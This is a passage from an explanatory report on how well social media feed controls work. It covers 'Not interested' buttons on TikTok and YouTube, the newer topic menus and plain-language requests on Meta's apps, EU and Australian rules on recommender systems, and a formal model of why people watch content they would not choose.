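Some platforms offer topic menus, but a ranking model that relies on embeddings contains no entry such as "interested in illness" for the woman who finished the TikTok clip about multiple sclerosis to delete. Each interest depends on many numbers in her embedding, all of which also affect many other interests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that her embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a typical recipe is at (0.5, 0.6) and a typical illness clip is at (0.7, 0.2). X's search multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.76 for the recipe and 0.68 for the illness clip. The smallest change that brings the illness total to zero moves her embedding to about (−0.10, 0.34). Her total for recipes then falls to 0.16, so she loses most of the recipes too. With hundreds of numbers in each embedding, an engineer could probably remove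 one interest with less damage, but the totals for topics that attract the same people would still tend to move together.

Even a precise edit might not last, because X's model uses the user's recent history at every request. An old view could produce the same predictions again unless the company also removed it from that history. YouTube lets users delete individual videos from their watch history themselves.

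Pressing "Not interested" is quick but gives the platform little information about what the user objects to. Li and colleagues classify the press as feedback on a single post rather than a class of posts, although the 21 interviewees who used it also wanted to stop similar content. The platform has to guess what counts as similar. For *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, Hong (2025) interviewed 28 Instagram users who had pressed the button more than twelve times in the past year. They sent Instagram the same signal for different reasons. One loved a dance style called waacking but disliked a particular dancer's version of it. Another had nothing against dance challenges but had seen too many of them. A third wanted to avoid posts about a personality type because an ex-girlfriend had it.

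Users sometimes object to when or how often they are shown something, rather than to the content itself. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) includes interviews with 15 users. One watched horror during the day but hated getting it at night. Another had searched for adult products once, out of curiosity, and kept seeing them.

Hong contrasts "Not interested" with blocks and word filters, such as those on X, which follow a fixed rule. A user who presses "Not interested" has to wait to see what effect it has.

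*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app whose users can press "Do not recommend" or report a video. Only about 29% of users did either even once during the period covered, in which the average user watched 7,417 videos. One press of such a button among thousands of watches and skips may have little influence unless the company weights it heavily, and later watching can outweigh it.

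### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested how well TikTok's "Not interested" button works against this competition. They ran the phone app on simulated Android devices rather than using the website, where Mosnar and colleagues found that likes and follows went missing.

To compare pressing the button with skipping, Kaplan and colleagues needed several accounts with the same viewing history, which they created by cloning. The TikTok app reports each watch and skip to the company's servers. The researchers recorded an existing account's reports, changed them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. The servers reject any report without a valid security code, so the researchers had a copy of the app generate one for each. This gave the new account the old one's viewing history without playing any videos.

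The researchers also needed to see a feed without changing it, since watching and skipping are both signals. The app requests upcoming videos from the server and reports what the user did with them in separate steps. The researchers could therefore repeat only the request and obtain an account's next 200 videos without sending TikTok any reaction.

They used this method to check the cloning. One account watched cooking videos that appeared in its feed, and the researchers cloned it four times. All five accounts then received far more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the five. But with 200 videos per account, the check could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points.

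The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, and had three phases of 200 videos each. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and creator's profile. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the share of cooking in these feeds was probably somewhat higher than reported.

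In phase 1, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share of baseline feed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

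Before the main runs of phase 2, Kaplan and colleagues tested the negative signals on cooking alone. They made six clones of a phase 1 account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

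The 30.5% is lower than the 44.5% in phase 1, perhaps because cloning copied only videos from the feed, not the 25 search results. This doesn't affect the comparison, since all six clones had the same gap in their histories. The statistical test treats every video as independent, although videos on the same account tend to be alike. If their correlation is ρ = 0.01, as assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation, the margin of error grows by a factor of about 1.7, and both differences would still be significant at the 99% level.

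The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic, or fifteen times in all. In each run they made four clones of the phase 1 account. Two skipped videos on the topic, and two pressed the button on them. Both signals reduced how often the topic appeared over the 200 videos in every run. Pressing the button reduced it significantly more than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the remaining five runs, skipping worked about as well.

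The accounts that pressed "Not interested" did so after watching the video. Each press therefore had to outweigh a new sign of interest, and it usually did. A person who presses the button immediately might get a stronger effect, but the experiment did not test this.

### What happened when the accounts started watching again

In phase 3, one account from each pair kept skipping or marking videos on the topic, while the other resumed watching them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its partner.

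| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

An account that had skipped the topic relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 5 of 15 for an account that had pressed the button, so the button's effect seems to last longer than that of skipping. The differences between topics are less certain. The seven relapses in ten runs on cooking and sports betting were split five and two, but a split that uneven would occur about one time in six even if both topics were equally prone to relapse.

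The counts also depend on a strict threshold. If the account that kept pressing the button saw ten videos on the topic, its partner had to see at least 25 for the difference to count. The topic may therefore have reappeared in some of the ten runs without a relapse after "Not interested", and it didn't necessarily dominate the feed when a relapse was counted.

Unwanted videos returned only after accounts started watching them again. No account stopped pressing the button while continuing to skip the videos. Some news coverage leaves this out. PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, a Hungarian report from June 2026, said that unwanted videos can return within minutes once a user stops marking them. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, from the researchers' own university, opens with a similar claim but later mentions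 that the accounts watched the videos.

A user would have to keep pressing the button for as long as she used the app if topics came back by themselves, but she could stop if they came back only when she watched them, as long as she skipped them. The models with forgetting described earlier predict that skipping should be enough, but this experiment can't confirm it. Researchers could test it on another group of accounts by pressing the button for 200 videos and then skipping everything.

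Whether a relapse in the feed is a failure depends on what the user wants, and the platform receives the same signals either way. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the feed to adapt, but someone trying to stop gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and want TikTok to keep applying their earlier "Not interested" presses.

Kaplan and colleagues list other ways their accounts differed from people. The accounts had only one interest and did not take up a new one, though a new interest might have pushed the old topic out faster. They also marked every video on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do. The researchers stress that a statistically significant reduction may still fall short of what users expect, so their results don't contradict people who say the button didn't work for them.

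Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as promised is a "dark pattern" and breaks the European Union's Digital Services Act. His argument depends on what users are promised, because the experiment is good evidence that pressing the button reduces a topic but much weaker evidence on whether it keeps the topic away. TikTok had not responded to the university's request for comment when the article appeared.

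### Mozilla's test with YouTube users

The best-known test of such buttons on real people is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), which studied YouTube's main site. It reported on 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The extension recorded nearly 568 million recommended videos.

It also added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* randomly assigned volunteers to five groups. In four of them, the button sent YouTube a different signal: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or the removal of the video from the watch history. In the fifth, a control group, the button sent nothing. All the volunteers could therefore reject a video in the same way, and only the signal that reached YouTube differed.

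The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. Assistants judged about 40,000 pairs by hand, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. For each signal, the researchers reported the percentage by which it reduced bad recommendations compared with the control group.

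*YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it 12%, and clicking "Not interested" 11%.

Only about 2.3% of the pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. If the reductions apply to that rate, a volunteer would get 23 bad recommendations in a thousand without any signal and about 20 with "Not interested", a difference hardly anyone could notice. "Don't recommend channel" would reduce the number to 13.

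"Don't recommend channel" is the most explicit of the four buttons, but YouTube sometimes still recommended videos from channels that volunteers had rejected with it. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button cut this to about 0.1%. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla considered this unlikely to explain every case.

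The effect of the buttons did not change significantly between the first week after a rejection and more than four weeks after it. This is some of the only evidence on how long such a signal lasts, and it suggests that the small effect did not fade. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in every group, including the control group.

YouTube rejected the study. According to Deccan Herald, its spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that Mozilla had not taken into account how the systems work. She said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube's point was that the controls apply to a particular video or channel. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure, which counts similar videos from any channel. But in making it, YouTube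 also concedes that the buttons weren't meant to do what many people wanted when they pressed them.

Tubefilter pointed out that the volunteers had chosen to install the extension, so they may not represent YouTube's users, and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's browser. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. A more serious problem is that volunteers in every group could also use YouTube's own buttons. Those who didn't see Mozilla's button gave YouTube about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched. If the control group gave feedback at a similar rate, its members were already reducing their bad recommendations, and the measured effects are too small.

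### Why test accounts found a much larger effect

In August 2022, a month before Mozilla published its report, Liu, Wu and Resnick of the University of Michigan tested the same controls with 140 automated accounts, 139 of which completed the test (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2024). Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then tried one way of removing the topic 40 times in a row, except for the control accounts, which only refreshed the homepage.

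The topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations rose from 2–11% to 20–37% after the 40 videos. Using "Not interested" then cut the share from 18% to zero for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for antitheism, from 28% to 10% for the political left and from 26% to 2% for the political right. Each of these figures comes from just 50 recommendations, but the fall was large for every topic.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
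|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | −88% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | −49% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% for watched videos, −30% for recommended ones |
| No signal | baseline | +32% |

The two studies roughly agree on "Don't recommend channel" but disagree sharply on "Not interested", which came last in one and first in the other. The number of presses can explain much of this difference. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them on any subject, whereas each test account pressed the button up to 40 times on one topic. If every press removed 11% of what was left of a topic, 18 presses would remove 88% of it (1 − 0.89¹⁸). A few dozen presses could therefore clear a topic even if a single press seems to have almost no effect.

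Repeated presses on "Don't recommend channel" did less to remove a topic than repeated presses on "Not interested". Liu, Wu and Resnick found that "Don't recommend channel" almost completely removed the channels on which the accounts had used it, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24% of the homepage. After "Not interested", channels that the account had never marked supplied at most 10%. To remove a topic with "Don't recommend channel", a user would have to reject every channel that covers it. YouTube's statement that its controls don't filter out topics may describe how the company designed them, but enough presses on "Not interested" came close to filtering out a topic.

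The test accounts also sent no conflicting signals, since they watched no videos while removing the topic and never pressed the button on anything else. A volunteer in Mozilla's study might reject one video about the war in Ukraine and later watch another. The Michigan result is therefore better evidence of what the button can do, while Mozilla's is better evidence of what it did in ordinary use.

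The outcome measures also differ. Mozilla asked whether a later video resembled one particular rejected video, which was rare even without any signal. Liu, Wu and Resnick asked whether a video's channel belonged to a broad topic that they had deliberately built up to a fifth or more of an account's homepage. A large, artificial concentration may be easier to reduce than a few scattered similar videos. The Michigan experiment also measured the result immediately and finished with each account within about six hours, so it can't show whether the topic stayed away.

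The 88% applies only to the homepage. Liu, Wu and Resnick also collected the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video, and none of the controls had a significant effect there. With "Not interested", the share of antitheist videos rose from 40% to 48%. The accounts always played the same video on the unwanted topic while collecting these recommendations, and the researchers suggest that the current video affects them more than any button the user has pressed before. Mozilla also found weaker effects beside videos than on the homepage, and its overall percentages combine the two.

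Neither study covers YouTube Shorts. A short-video feed resembles the homepage because the user hasn't picked a video for the platform to match, but it also resembles the recommendations beside a video because something is always playing. The first cooking test on TikTok, where "Not interested" cut videos on the topic by 84% compared with continued watching, is close to the homepage result. Both tests used accounts that pressed the button at every opportunity.

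### Whether people find, understand and trust the buttons

People can only benefit from a button if they know about it. On TikTok, "Not interested" appears when the user presses and holds a video or opens the share menu, which Kaplan and colleagues consider unintuitive. On YouTube, it was in a three-dot menu. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of all such users.

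| YouTube control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Removal from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The figures for use include only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come only from those who had used it. About 44% of respondents had never heard of "Not interested", the most effective control in the researchers' test. Those who had used it rated it below "Don't recommend channel". Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that this contradicts their test, but it fits well with Mozilla's results, in which "Don't recommend channel" came first and removal from the watch history second. Most people probably press a button a few times rather than forty,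 so their experience should be closer to that of Mozilla's volunteers.

Making the button easier to reach increases its use. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few very active people made it too uncertain. Among volunteers who had given feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. The extra button did not reduce the number of videos people watched. If the effects of repeated presses add up, as the Michigan test suggests, a button that people press twice as often should also work better for them.

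Many users doubt that the buttons do anything. In Mozilla's survey of 2,757 people, 39.3% felt that YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics. The Engadget article *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reports that some users had resorted to watching videos while logged out or through a VPN. Twelve of the 15 people interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* were unhappy that they couldn't tell whether the platform was processing their feedback.

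This uncertainty can lead people to give up. *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026) looks at what happens when opening a friend's memes changes a person's recommendations. Eighteen participants either pressed "Not interested" only on specific posts or scrolled past. They couldn't tell whether the button worked, and blocking a friend would have hurt the friendship, so most put up with the unwanted posts.

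Hong's interviewees had not given up, and they had theories about why the button sometimes failed. Some believed that watching a video cancels out a press. One of them noted that viewers can recognise a gossip post from its first image but may have to watch a Reel to the end before they know they don't want it. Others thought that a topic disappears only after many presses, and one sometimes scrolled through the feed and pressed the button on every disliked post to "beat the algorithm".

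Experiments on other platforms give both theories some support. Topics returned on TikTok when accounts started watching them again, and pressing the button many times in a row nearly cleared topics from YouTube's homepage. But TikTok accounts that always watched a video just before marking it still saw the topic decline, so watching first did not cancel the press. Other interviewees suspected that Instagram ignores the button as long as posts attract attention. None of the experiments described here tested Instagram.

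Users have no good way to check such suspicions, because they see the unwanted videos that still appear but not the ones that pressing the button kept out. Hong chose Instagram for the interviews because it keeps a list of the posts a user has marked, but the list doesn't show what changed as a result.

A lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that did not work, as part of experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. Mozilla's control group also had a button that sent no feedback, but those volunteers had signed up for a study.

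## Topic menus, plain-language requests and feeds without profiling

When a user presses "Not interested", the platform has to guess what they objected to. Since 2024, several companies have added controls that let people name the subject. If the woman who finished the clip about multiple sclerosis had seen it on Facebook, she could now type that she wants fewer videos about illness and more recipes. Users can therefore correct a feed directly, but it is less clear how much a request counts when their behaviour contradicts it.

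### What users can ask for

| Control | Available since | How the user states a preference |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: Manage Topics | 2024 | Moves a slider for each broad topic |
| TikTok: Smart Keyword Filters | 2025 | Enters a word to avoid |
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | December 2025 (Reels), June 2026 (main feed) | Edits a list of inferred interests |
| Threads: Dear Algo | February 2026 | Writes a public post |
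| Threads: Your Algo | June 2026 | Makes a private request |
| Facebook: Your Algorithm | October 2026 (text requests) | Edits a list of inferred interests or types a request |

TikTok's sliders cover subjects such as sports, travel, food and current affairs, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. In late 2025 the menu had 12 topics, and mental health was not among them, so people who wanted fewer videos about depression had no slider for that. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that TikTok also tells users the sliders don't remove a subject entirely. The keyword filters are more precise and also catch related words, so a user who filters out "remodeling" sees less about "renovation" too.

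Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, explained in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that the company's tool uses AI to summarise a user's interests from their activity, and that users can remove any it gets wrong. They can also add interests, and tap on one to see examples of the videos it covers, according to Social Media Today. The Next Web (2026) reported that a change applies to the main feed, Reels and the Explore page at once.

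Instagram's controls don't let users ask for more posts from accounts they follow, a popular request that the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) gives as an exception. In June 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, presented prototypes that would open the controls with a swipe or place them between Reels. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the prototypes still didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

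Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change. Meta took the idea from users who had jokingly begun posts with "dear threads algo". A public post is an awkward way to ask for less about an illness, because it shows other people that the user has been thinking about it. In June 2026 Meta added Your Algo, which WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* describes as a personal setting. Users make these requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days.

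Facebook users could already add and remove topics when Meta introduced typed requests in October 2026. The requests work in both the main feed and Reels, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). Facebook may now also ask a follow-up question when a user presses "Not interested", which would let people like Hong's Instagram interviewees explain why they pressed it.

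The controls on YouTube and X that researchers have studied most closely apply to something narrower than a topic, such as a video, channel, author or word. But some, such as X's filter for muted words, are firmer.

### From a request to a ranking

A user can delete "illness" from Instagram's list, but a ranking model that relies on embeddings has no matching entry to delete, so the company has to decide which posts the label covers and how removing it changes their scores.

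Meta has explained part of how this works on Facebook. According to Trattner, the company says that a large language model interprets what users write, that recommendations can change within the same session, and that the system combines the instructions with existing signals. Those signals can therefore outweigh a user's request.

In the earlier example with invented figures, a second clip about multiple sclerosis had a ranking score of 0.62 and a pasta recipe had 0.56. Suppose the user asks for less about illness, and the platform multiplies the scores of such clips by 0.8. The clip falls to about 0.50, and the recipe goes first. The user then finishes a few illness clips, and the model raises its estimate that she will finish the next one from 50% to 70%. The clip now scores 0.82 before the reduction and about 0.66 after it, so it ranks above the recipe again even though her request is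 still in force. If the platform removed illness clips before ranking, as X does with muted words, they would stay out of her feed whatever she had watched.

This weakness matters less to people who want more of something. A feed that relies only on past views can't detect an interest in a topic it has never shown, just as a Pólya urn with no red balls never produces one. A request can introduce that topic. Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook gives an added topic extra weight for a limited period. If the user watches the resulting videos, those views can sustain the topic after the extra weight ends. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, described the same process in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. He said the request expires after three days, but the main algorithm keeps showing such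 posts to people who engaged with many of them.

A request to see less of a topic competes with views that the platform has already recorded. Whether the topic returns when the request expires depends on how quickly the system discounts those views. Suppose a user sees 332 videos a day, the average in the TikTok histories that Masood and colleagues collected, and watches nothing on the unwanted topic while her request is active.

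| Length of the request | Influence left if old views lose 1% per new video | Influence left if old views lose 0.1% per new video |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.6% | 72% |
| Three days | Less than 0.01% | 37% |
| Seven days | Practically none | 10% |

At the faster forgetting rate, a three-day request would have almost the same effect as a permanent one. At the slower rate, more than a third of the old influence would remain on the fourth day, and the topic could return without any new sign of interest. People on Threads may scroll at a different pace, but both outcomes are possible there.

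A request for more is also easier to check than a request for less. Threads adds a line of text to posts that it shows because of a request, but users never see the posts that a request for less keeps out. Hayes said the feed should change within minutes of approval. Threads rejects some requests, mainly because the requested content breaks its rules or because there isn't enough of it.

### A real say or one more signal

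The companies present these tools as returning some of the influence users lost when feeds filled with strangers' posts. An essay about Your Algorithm that Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces admits that the accounts people follow matter less and less, but defends recommendations as a technical achievement. Mosseri has also argued that older ranking models were opaque to users, and that language models can now show people why they see something and let them say what they want.

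Some commentators doubt that much has changed. Social Media Today wrote that Instagram's control gives people "at least the illusion" of influence. The TechCrunch article notes that better-tailored feeds also raise engagement, which is what the companies want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has interviewed platform designers and product managers, found that companies often tie staff performance measures and incentives to engagement.

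The tools can still be useful despite that incentive, because the company's interest and the user's often coincide. Someone who asks for more baseball and then watches it gets a better feed and uses the platform more. Their interests conflict when a person asks for less of something she reliably watches. Honouring that request may reduce viewing time, at least in the short run, although other engagement rose when Facebook experimented with showing less borderline nudity. The feed would then differ depending on whether the platform treated the request as a binding rule or as an extra signal, so a test of these tools should concentrate on such requests.

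### What outsiders have found

Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. The Annenberg School for Communication summarises his review in *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy identified nine common types of control. Most of the platforms let users intervene directly in some way, but the options vary widely and are quite limited. He also wrote that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the tools alter feeds. His review is good evidence of which controls teenagers have, but it does not establish how using them changes what teenagers are shown.

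Topic controls work less well when videos are mislabelled. In an informal trial described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added snowboarding as a topic and later opened Reels. The first clip was labelled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. This suggests that the feed can change quickly, but one clip on one account is little evidence of how strongly the system responds. The wrong label would be a minor nuisance to someone who wanted more winter sports, but for someone trying to avoid a subject, similar mistakes could leave unwanted videos in the feed and remove others that they enjoy.

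The cloning method that Kaplan and colleagues used to test "Not interested" on TikTok could also test these controls. A researcher could give two groups of accounts the same history of illness videos, have only one group ask for less of the topic, and count the illness videos in both feeds. Every account would then watch the same few illness clips, and the researcher would count again. If the two feeds differed at first but not after the new views, later behaviour would have outweighed the request. If they still differed, the request would be working more like a rule than a signal.

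With 200 recommendations per account and the earlier sample-size assumptions, each group would need about seven accounts to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, and almost 60 accounts to detect a fall from 3% to 2%. Trattner calls for similar tests over time to find out whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces it compared with a suitable baseline.

### Feeling in control

Asking users whether they feel in control can't replace such a test. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, changed how TikTok's website plays videos without changing how it ranks them. One function of their browser extension stopped videos from playing until the user tapped them. The other interrupted the endless scroll after a fixed number of videos and made the user choose to continue.

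Twenty people aged 21 to 28 logged into their own TikTok accounts on a tablet and tried four versions of the feed in varying order. A researcher stopped each session after 4 to 12 minutes. The participants then guessed how long it had lasted and answered an 11-item questionnaire on their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

| Version of the feed | Average agency score | Average overestimate of session length |
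|---|---|---|
| Standard TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Interrupted scroll | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Tapping to play raised the agency score by about 0.7 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The interrupted scroll alone had no significant effect. The time estimates are weaker evidence because they varied widely from person to person. With tap to play, the standard deviation was 339 seconds, while the average improved by 71 seconds. Monge Roffarello and De Luca warn that the sample was small and uniform, and that the results may reflect how much effort each change required rather than the feature it replaced.

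The participants still preferred the interrupted scroll. Some said they open TikTok to be carried along, and that having to tap every video would spoil it.

The most useful result for topic menus is that people felt more in control without gaining any new influence over which videos TikTok recommended. A company could therefore truthfully report that a menu makes users feel in control even if it hardly changes their feeds. A control may also work while users doubt it, as with the people who suspected that "Not interested" does nothing.

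People can also feel in control of a feed without using its controls. When Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, tested a set of controls with children, almost all of them said the controls were easy to understand and made them feel in control. While browsing a test feed, 29% disliked at least one post, but only 5% pressed "Not interested" on one. The children may have seen little that they wanted to avoid, but a control can't correct many feeds if few people use it.

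Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, consider poor usability a major barrier to adopting feed controls. They built a system called PILOT for the social network Bluesky, which already lets people choose feeds made by outside developers. Instagram's prototypes reflect similar reasoning, since they move the controls from a settings menu into the feed.

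### Starting again

A user who can't find the right topic to remove may prefer to restart the whole feed. TikTok lets people refresh their feed, and Instagram began testing a reset in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Instagram's reset restarts recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed and lets users review the accounts they follow. The reset doesn't delete their data from the app.

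After a reset, Instagram personalises recommendations again from whatever the user does next. If the system treats them like a new user, the first few videos they watch affect their recommendations far more than a few videos would have the day before, as in the Beta example. A woman who reset her feed to get rid of illness videos, and then finished one out of curiosity, might bring the topic back faster than if she had left her account alone.

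A reset also removes recipe recommendations along with those about the illness. Trattner distinguishes people who want a fresh start, and may be glad to have the system learn again, from people who have rejected one inference and expect it to stay rejected. A reset serves only those who want a fresh start.

### What the law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling broadly means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict things such as their interests. In such a feed, watching a clip about multiple sclerosis for forty seconds should not affect the next video, because the system may not use that time to infer what the viewer likes. It also can't use her viewing to show her more of the recipes she likes.

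Article 27 covers a wider range of platforms and requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence those parameters. A parameter here is a main criterion for choosing posts, such as a user's past likes, not one of the millions of numbers inside a prediction model. If a platform offers several ways to order posts, users must be able to choose and change their preferred option directly. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

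A feed without profiling can rank posts by general popularity or show the newest posts from followed accounts first. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings from March 2026, includes a feed of the second kind, along with an option to snooze suggested posts for 30 days. An essay in Tech Policy Press objects that laws focused on personal data don't give users what they want, and argues that the law should make companies offer finer control. The objection fits the woman in the example, who would have to give up recommendations based on her love of cooking to escape those based on one clip. But a feed without profiling has an advantage over any topic menu, because its effect doesn't depend on how the platform weighs a request against her behaviour.

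European policy goes further for children. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. Lasting effects are a demanding standard, given the relapses Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok.

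Australia's government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 that would require platforms to provide "user empowerment tools". The draft doesn't yet specify these tools, but the government promoted the idea under the slogan "My Feed, My Way", and news coverage focused on a switch to turn off the algorithm. In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) welcome the broader law, which would make online services look for foreseeable risks and act on them, but reject the idea that algorithms are harmful in themselves.

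Trattner proposes letting users pause individual topics for a set period. If a user pauses a topic for a month, it should stay paused even if she reads an article about it in the second week. She should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, still find the subject through search, and learn what the platform will show her instead. The European Union is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could include such rules. Trattner would still allow a "show less" setting to adapt to what the user watches later, provided the platform makes this clear when she chooses it.

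## Why people watch what they would not choose, and how short clips gain from it

A feed that adapts to what people watch serves them well only if they watch what they want to see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The bowl looks the same in both cases, so even a host who wants to please the guest can make things worse.

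In their model, the platform likewise wants its users to be better off, but it can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from mistaking behaviour for preference. A company that also wanted to sell advertising would have a further reason to keep people watching.

### A user with two minds

The model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as her real ones. She watches one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens.

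| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v̄ | Average value of an item to the reflective part, while it still wants more |
| W | Value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more |
| p | Chance that an item triggers an impulse to watch another ("moreishness") |

The impulsive part reacts first and, with probability p, takes the user straight to the next item without her considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective part decides, and she continues only if she still wants more and expects the rest of the visit to be worth her time.

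On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items, and each is worth v̄ − W more to her than the alternative. Once she has had enough, she can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse, so she watches another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each.

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value of a visit is negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 0.5, so she wants two items on average.

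| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | She stays away |

A company that tried increasingly moreish content would see its sessions triple in length and then disappear as users quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

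Longer sessions can also mean that the feed has improved. If the content had no moreishness but q rose to 0.8, she would again watch five items on average, and the visit would be worth 10 instead of 1. A company that knew only the average session length couldn't tell the two feeds apart.

Moreish content may also be better. Suppose v̄ rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The visit is then worth most, about 4.2, when p is 0.29, while session length peaks when p is 0.85 and the visit is worth nothing. A company that raises engagement by increasing p therefore makes the visit more valuable only until p reaches 0.29.

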